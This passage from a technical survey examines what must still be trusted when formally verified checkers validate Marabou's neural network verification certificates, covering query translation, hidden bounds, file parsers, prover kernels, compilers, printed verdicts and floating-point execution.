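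Even a carefully written file can be ambiguous. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists what version 1.0 of the language lacks. Version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so verifiers have implemented incompatible variants. It has no types, so an author cannot state whether numbers are real or floating-point. It has no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem. ONNX has the same weakness. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence, without a formula.

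Version 2.0 adds a grammar, a type system and a semantics, which Roy and colleagues have formalised in the theorem prover Agda. ONNX has no formal definition yet and changes with every release, so they defined the language relative to a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply, such as its number types and the mathematical function that each model computes. Once someone supplies these for a particular ONNX version, every query has an exact meaning. A simple change to the theory makes all numbers real, as Marabou's certificates require.

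Nobody has yet supplied the theory for ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses, but it had announced no release date by 2026. Another gap is that a VNN-LIB query specifies only the types and dimensions of a network. The user names the model file when starting the verifier, so an outdated model with the same types and dimensions would cause no error. Storing the model file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, with the certificate would expose the mix-up.

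### Translation into a query

Marabou converts the two files into the tableau, the bounds and the list of ReLU constraints. Suppose it dropped the weight 2 from row 3 of the running example, making the row −f1 + f2 − y = 0. In the resulting query, y can never exceed 0. Marabou could then write a valid certificate that no output lies in [1/2, 5], although the real network produces y = 1.

The checker cannot detect this, because Marabou, the program whose answer is being checked, writes both the query and the proof tree into the same JSON file. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem to cover this step. This requires a verified function that builds the query, like the one outlined earlier for Isabelle, so that Marabou would supply only the tree.

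Until such a function exists, a developer can test the translation by running the network. The values from every run, safe or not, must satisfy the rows and the ReLU constraints. The input (0, 1) gives f1 = f2 = y = 1, and substituting these values into the faulty row gives −1 instead of 0. Any input with x2 > x1 would expose this mistake. The test should use exact fractions, because rounding makes even a correct row differ slightly from 0.

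### Hidden bounds

A wrong hidden bound can make a false claim pass even if the translation is otherwise perfect. Take the query that forbids y in [1/2, 5]. The input (0, 1) gives y = 1, so the correct answer is SAT. Now suppose a bug in the preprocessing stores f2 ≤ 1/5 instead of f2 ≤ 1. A certificate with a single leaf and the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) selects row 3, and the leaf sum is

S = −0 + 2·(1/5) − 1/2 = −1/10

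The checker accepts the certificate even though the safety claim is false. The violating input has f2 = 1, which the false bound f2 ≤ 1/5 excludes. The soundness theorem still holds, because no solution of the equations has f1 ≥ 0, f2 ≤ 1/5 and y ≥ 1/2.

The published Imandra checker cannot detect this error. Desmartin and colleagues treat the hidden bounds as part of the query, and their top-level function adds only structural checks, such as checks on dimensions. Neither their paper nor their repository's README describes a step that recomputes the bounds. Marabou's native checker starts from the same stored bounds, so the two checkers' agreement on all 456 certificates in the speed test is no evidence that the bounds were right.

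Running the network on random inputs would quickly reveal f2 ≤ 1/5, since about a third of all inputs in the example violate it. It would almost never reveal a bound such as f2 ≤ 1 − 10⁻⁹, which excludes only a tiny region around (0, 1). To rule out every such error, the checker can compute the hidden bounds itself with a verified interval pass. The pass starts from the input bounds and goes through the network in order:

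| Variable | Rule | Computed interval | Stored interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 2x1 + x2 | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| z2 | x2 − x1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| f1 | max(z1, 0) | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| f2 | max(z2, 0) | [0, 1] | **[0, 1/5]** |
| aux1 | max(−z1, 0) | [0, 0] | [0, 3] |
| aux2 | max(−z2, 0) | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |

Each stored interval must contain the computed one. The loose bounds on the auxiliary variables pass this test, but the false bound on f2 fails it. The developer would have to prove the following theorem about the pass:

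```
if   the interval pass accepts the query (A, u, l, C)
and  A·x = 0, and x satisfies every ReLU constraint in C
and  the inputs in x lie within their bounds
then every hidden variable in x lies within its bounds
```

This, together with the soundness theorem, removes the hidden bounds from the conclusion. An accepted certificate would then mean that no values satisfy the equations, the ReLU constraints, and the bounds on the inputs and outputs. TorchLean and Stell's Isabelle work already contain proofs of this kind, but an Imandra developer would have to write a new one.

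The pass requires the variable that each row defines and the order of the definitions. The certificate can supply both, because a wrong order only makes the pass fail. The pass adds little computation, since it runs once per query and not at every leaf. For the robot controller in the speed test, it would take less work than two leaf tests that skip zeros.

Marabou rounds its numbers, which can make a correct bound slightly too tight. The checker can handle this by ignoring the stored bounds and using its own, which hardly changes the leaf sums. Marabou may also have computed some bounds with a sharper method than interval arithmetic. If a proof relies on a much tighter bound of this kind, the certificate has to justify it, for example with the vectors and ReLU bound rules described earlier.

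### Two readers for one file

The code that reads the query from the JSON file belongs to the trusted base, but the code that reads the proof tree does not, because the soundness theorem covers every certificate. If that code garbles a vector, the checker tests the garbled vector and either rejects it or finds that it still proves a contradiction, in which case the answer is right.

An error in reading the query can make the checker verify the wrong property. Suppose the file forbids y in [1/2, 5], but the reader loads 3/2 as the lower bound. The checker then accepts the two-leaf certificate from the running example, which correctly proves that no output lies in [3/2, 5]. The user takes it as proof that no output lies in [1/2, 5], although some output does.

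A verified parser would solve this problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes checkers that AI agents wrote and proved correct. They check the results of SAT solvers, SMT solvers and answer-set solvers, which handle a kind of logic program. None of them checks neural networks, but the same questions of trust arise. The theorem for the fast SAT checker says that if the checker accepts, then the bytes of the input file, read according to a reviewed grammar, give a formula with no solution.

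Philipp's results also show how easily an unverified reader can go wrong. The reader for queries about floating-point numbers passed the agents' own tests, but when a reviewer made 18 deliberate changes to it, those tests missed 15 of them. Three of the 15 were unsound, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 changes. In another case, two programs split the same crafted text into symbols differently, so one program confirmed that a query had the intended meaning while the other certified a different query.

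A developer can keep a network checker's reader small by choosing a plain format, such as a list of whole-number fractions, instead of general JSON. The checker could also write the query back out from memory for a separate script to compare with the original network and property. This comparison would catch the misread bound above, though it would not be a proof.

### The theorem and the prover

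The definitions in the theorem must still be trusted, but a developer can test them on known cases. For the input (0, 1), the nine variables of the running example have the values (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). The definition of a solution should accept this list for the query that forbids [1/2, 5] and reject it for the query that forbids [3/2, 5]. Definitions in Imandra are also programs, so each check takes one command.

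A bug in the prover could let it accept a false lemma, such as the misprinted one about ReLU splits. Isabelle/HOL limits this risk with a small kernel that checks every theorem, so errors in its much larger proof-search tools cannot create false theorems. HOL4 and Lean also have kernels. Desmartin and colleagues don't describe a separate kernel for Imandra. Their printed proof of the Farkas lemma ends with Imandra's simplifier reducing the goal to "true". A cautious auditor should therefore include the simplifier and the induction engine in what must be trusted.

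The version of Imandra also matters, because someone who proves the theorem in one version and runs the checker in another relies on the code having the same meaning in both. The README contains commands for the original Imandra, but the proofs printed in the 2025 paper use a syntax that Imandra's documentation introduces with its successor, ImandraX. The documentation lists some differences between the two. For example, in ImandraX the OCaml library's exact fractions are no longer the same type as Imandra's real numbers.

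ImandraX also proves all statements in parallel, assuming for each one that the earlier lemmas are true. The soundness theorem can therefore appear as proved even if a lemma it depends on has failed. An auditor should run the command that checks every theorem in the file and make sure none fails.

### From a proof to a running program

The theorem is about functions, but the processor executes machine code. Desmartin and colleagues use Imandra's extraction tool to produce OCaml code, which they compile with a standard OCaml compiler. They state that the extracted code keeps Imandra's semantics, including its exact arithmetic, but nobody has verified the extraction tool, the compiler or the Zarith library. A compiler bug that turned the test S < 0 into S ≤ 0 would make the checker unsound. Users who run the checker in Imandra's program mode must trust Imandra to execute the code correctly.

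Philipp generated checkers with Isabelle's code generator, so their users must also trust the generator and the Standard ML compiler MLton. CakeML's compiler is verified, and Hupel and Nipkow have built a verified compiler from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML. A developer could therefore do the proofs in Isabelle without trusting an ordinary compiler.

Speed may influence the choice of checker. Philipp's agents wrote most checkers first in Isabelle and then in Rust, and proved the Rust versions correct with the verifier Verus. On the largest answer-set proof, the Rust checker was 30 to 45 times as fast as the code generated from Isabelle and used far less memory. The Rust SAT checker was also about 8 times as fast as the CakeML checker cake_lpr. However, the Rust programs depend on an unverified compiler and on definitions that the agents copied from Isabelle line by line. Reviews and tests suggest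 that the copied definitions match the originals, but there is no proof that they do.

For each certificate, the developer can have Lean's kernel evaluate the checker, which produces a theorem that depends only on the kernel and the definitions. For the running example, the kernel evaluates two short sums with exact fractions. But a large certificate contains hundreds of thousands of vectors, and the kernel is much slower than compiled code. Alternatively, the developer can use the tactic native_decide, which runs compiled code and accepts its result as part of a proof. Philipp points out that part of the check then depends on Lean's compiler rather than its kernel. The resulting theorem looks the same as any other, so an auditor has to list its axioms in Lean to tell the difference.

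### The printed verdict

A program can compute the right answer but print the wrong one. In an early version of Philipp's SAT checker, the proof covered the check but not the code that reported the result. After someone swapped the calls for acceptance and rejection, the program still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp tried six such changes by hand, and all of them initially passed.

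The agents then gave the reporting function a precondition, so the program can call it only where Verus can prove the soundness claim. Verification now catches all 23 changes of this kind that Philipp tried on the three Rust checkers. The few lines that write the text to the screen remain trusted.

The theorem for the Imandra checker covers a function that returns true or false, but not the small OCaml program that opens the file, calls the checker and prints the result. An auditor should read this program and confirm that it calls valid_proof and not just check_tree. The developer should also run it on certificates that must fail, such as the running example with its two vectors swapped. CakeML can extend a proof to a program's output, and the theorem by Yang and colleagues covers what their checker reports. When Lean's kernel evaluates a check, the result is a theorem, so there is no printed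 verdict to trust.

### Comparing the routes

No route removes the definitions or the link between the query and the network. The routes differ in what else they leave trusted:

| Route | Trusted for the proof | Trusted for running the check | Published sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imandra | Imandra, including its simplifier and induction | Extraction tool, OCaml compiler, Zarith, file reader, printing | check_tree: 15 lines (verified) |
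| Isabelle/HOL with generated code | Isabelle's kernel and Poly/ML, the system it runs on | Code generator, ML compiler, file reader, printing | SAT checker: 26 lines of definitions, 324 of reader and driver |
| Isabelle/HOL and Rust | Verus and the copied definitions | Rust compiler and standard library, input and output code | SAT checker: 276 lines of copied definitions, 434 of input and output |
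| CakeML | HOL4's kernel | The model of the processor and operating system | – |
| Lean, evaluated by the kernel | Lean's kernel | Nothing further | – |
| Lean, compiled | Lean's kernel | Lean's compiler and runtime | – |

The line counts for Isabelle and Rust come from Philipp. They are for a SAT checker, whose definitions are simpler than those for a network, and they exclude the kernels and compilers. Across all of Philipp's checkers, a person has to review 2,546 lines of Isabelle definitions, and the copies for Verus add 2,538. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, and no human reviewed the generated code or proofs.

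Philipp's list of trusted parts resembles the one for network checkers: kernels, compilers, parsers, definitions and the code that prints verdicts. It no longer includes the solvers, the certificates, the programs that read certificates, or the agents' own reports. A separate tool searches the code for shortcuts such as "sorry", which tells Isabelle to accept a statement without proof, and checks them against a written list of permitted ones. The developer of a network checker could adopt this practice with little effort.

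For a new network checker, CakeML and kernel evaluation in Lean leave the least to trust, but both would require a developer to redo the soundness proof that already exists in Imandra. A developer who starts from the Imandra checker would gain more by first adding the interval pass and a verified translation. Their absence affects every route in the table, and a verified compiler would not have caught the false bound f2 ≤ 1/5.

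### The network that runs

The query describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this difference can invalidate the guarantee of a formally verified tool. The tool, by Tobler and others, certifies that an image classifier gives the same label for every input within a certain distance of a given one, by comparing the winning class's lead with a limit on how fast the outputs can change. It computes the limit and makes the comparison in exact arithmetic, so the failure does not come from rounding in the tool itself.

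Murray first searched three ordinary image classifiers for pairs of nearby inputs that contradict a certificate when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Such pairs exist for all three, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the distances normally used for these models, a search over ordinary images found none. The certificates held at those distances because rounding errors in these networks are tiny, but the tool never checks that they are.

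An adversary who controls the weights can make the errors large. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. These changes almost exactly cancel in real arithmetic. The changed network still labelled 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the tool certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found a nearby image that received a different label. Murray used the same attack on two other classifiers and refuted 204 and 370 certificates. These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss violations.

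In the running example, adding 16,777,216 to both z1 and the output leaves the network's function unchanged in real arithmetic, because the addition to the output cancels the increase in f1. The output is still at most 1, so an exact checker would rightly accept a certificate that no output lies in [3/2, 5]. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the input (0, 1) violates this property. The exact value of z1 is 16,777,217, which this format cannot represent, so it rounds to 16,777,216. The rounding removes the contribution of x2 to f1, and the output is 2·1 − 16,777,216 + 16,777,216 = 2, which is in the forbidden range.

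To fix this, Murray computes a limit on how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within the given distance. The winning class must then lead by enough to absorb this error as well. The method also includes conditions that rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format. The new check certifies fewer inputs, but the loss was small for every model except the one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, assuming some standard facts about matrices. The program that applies the theory is separate, unverified Python code, so this route has the same gap between proof and program as the ones above.

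A similar margin would work for Marabou's certificates. Suppose rounding is proved to change the output of the original running example by at most 1/4 anywhere in the input region. The user can then use Marabou to rule out the range [5/4, 21/4] instead of [3/2, 5]. The real-number output never exceeds 1, so the answer is still UNSAT, and the deployed network cannot reach the original range. For the altered network, the rounding error at (0, 1) is 1, so the 1/4 bound cannot be proved.

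The two networks can differ in more than rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers work on an ONNX translation of the trained network, and that this translation can introduce errors. Running the verified file on the device avoids a further conversion. If the device uses a compressed version with fewer digits per weight, verification should cover that version.

### Passing the result to a larger proof

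To show how a proof about a whole system can use a property of its network, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use a car that a neural network steers through gusts of wind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. They prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the network satisfies one condition. If the current and previous sensor readings, s and p, lie between −3.25 and 3.25, its output v must satisfy

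|v + 2s − p| < 1.25

The user writes this condition once in the language Vehicle. Its compiler translates the condition into queries for Marabou and into a statement that the theorem prover takes as an assumption. The prover receives only a name for the network, not the network itself. This makes the method practical for large models, but it also means that a wrong answer from Marabou leads to no contradiction that could warn the user, because the assumption is consistent as long as some function satisfies it.

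Vehicle stores the location and hash of the verified network file so that it can detect later changes. Daggitt and colleagues have connected this record to Agda and Rocq but not yet to Isabelle/HOL or Imandra. The compiler must also be trusted. Its export code for each prover ranges from 720 lines for Rocq to 981 for Isabelle. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mismatch in meaning low because Vehicle is a much smaller language than a prover's logic. They give a written proof that one stage of the translation preserves meaning, but it assumes that the type checker and other parts of the compiler work correctly.

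A verified checker could remove the need to trust Marabou's answer. Vehicle would store the certificates with the hash and run the checker before a prover could use the assumption. It would also have to confirm that no certificate is missing. In the car example, a violation means that v + 2s − p is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. The checker's query format allows only one range per variable, so these two cases need separate queries and certificates. If Vehicle accepted the condition with only one certificate, the other case would remain unproved.
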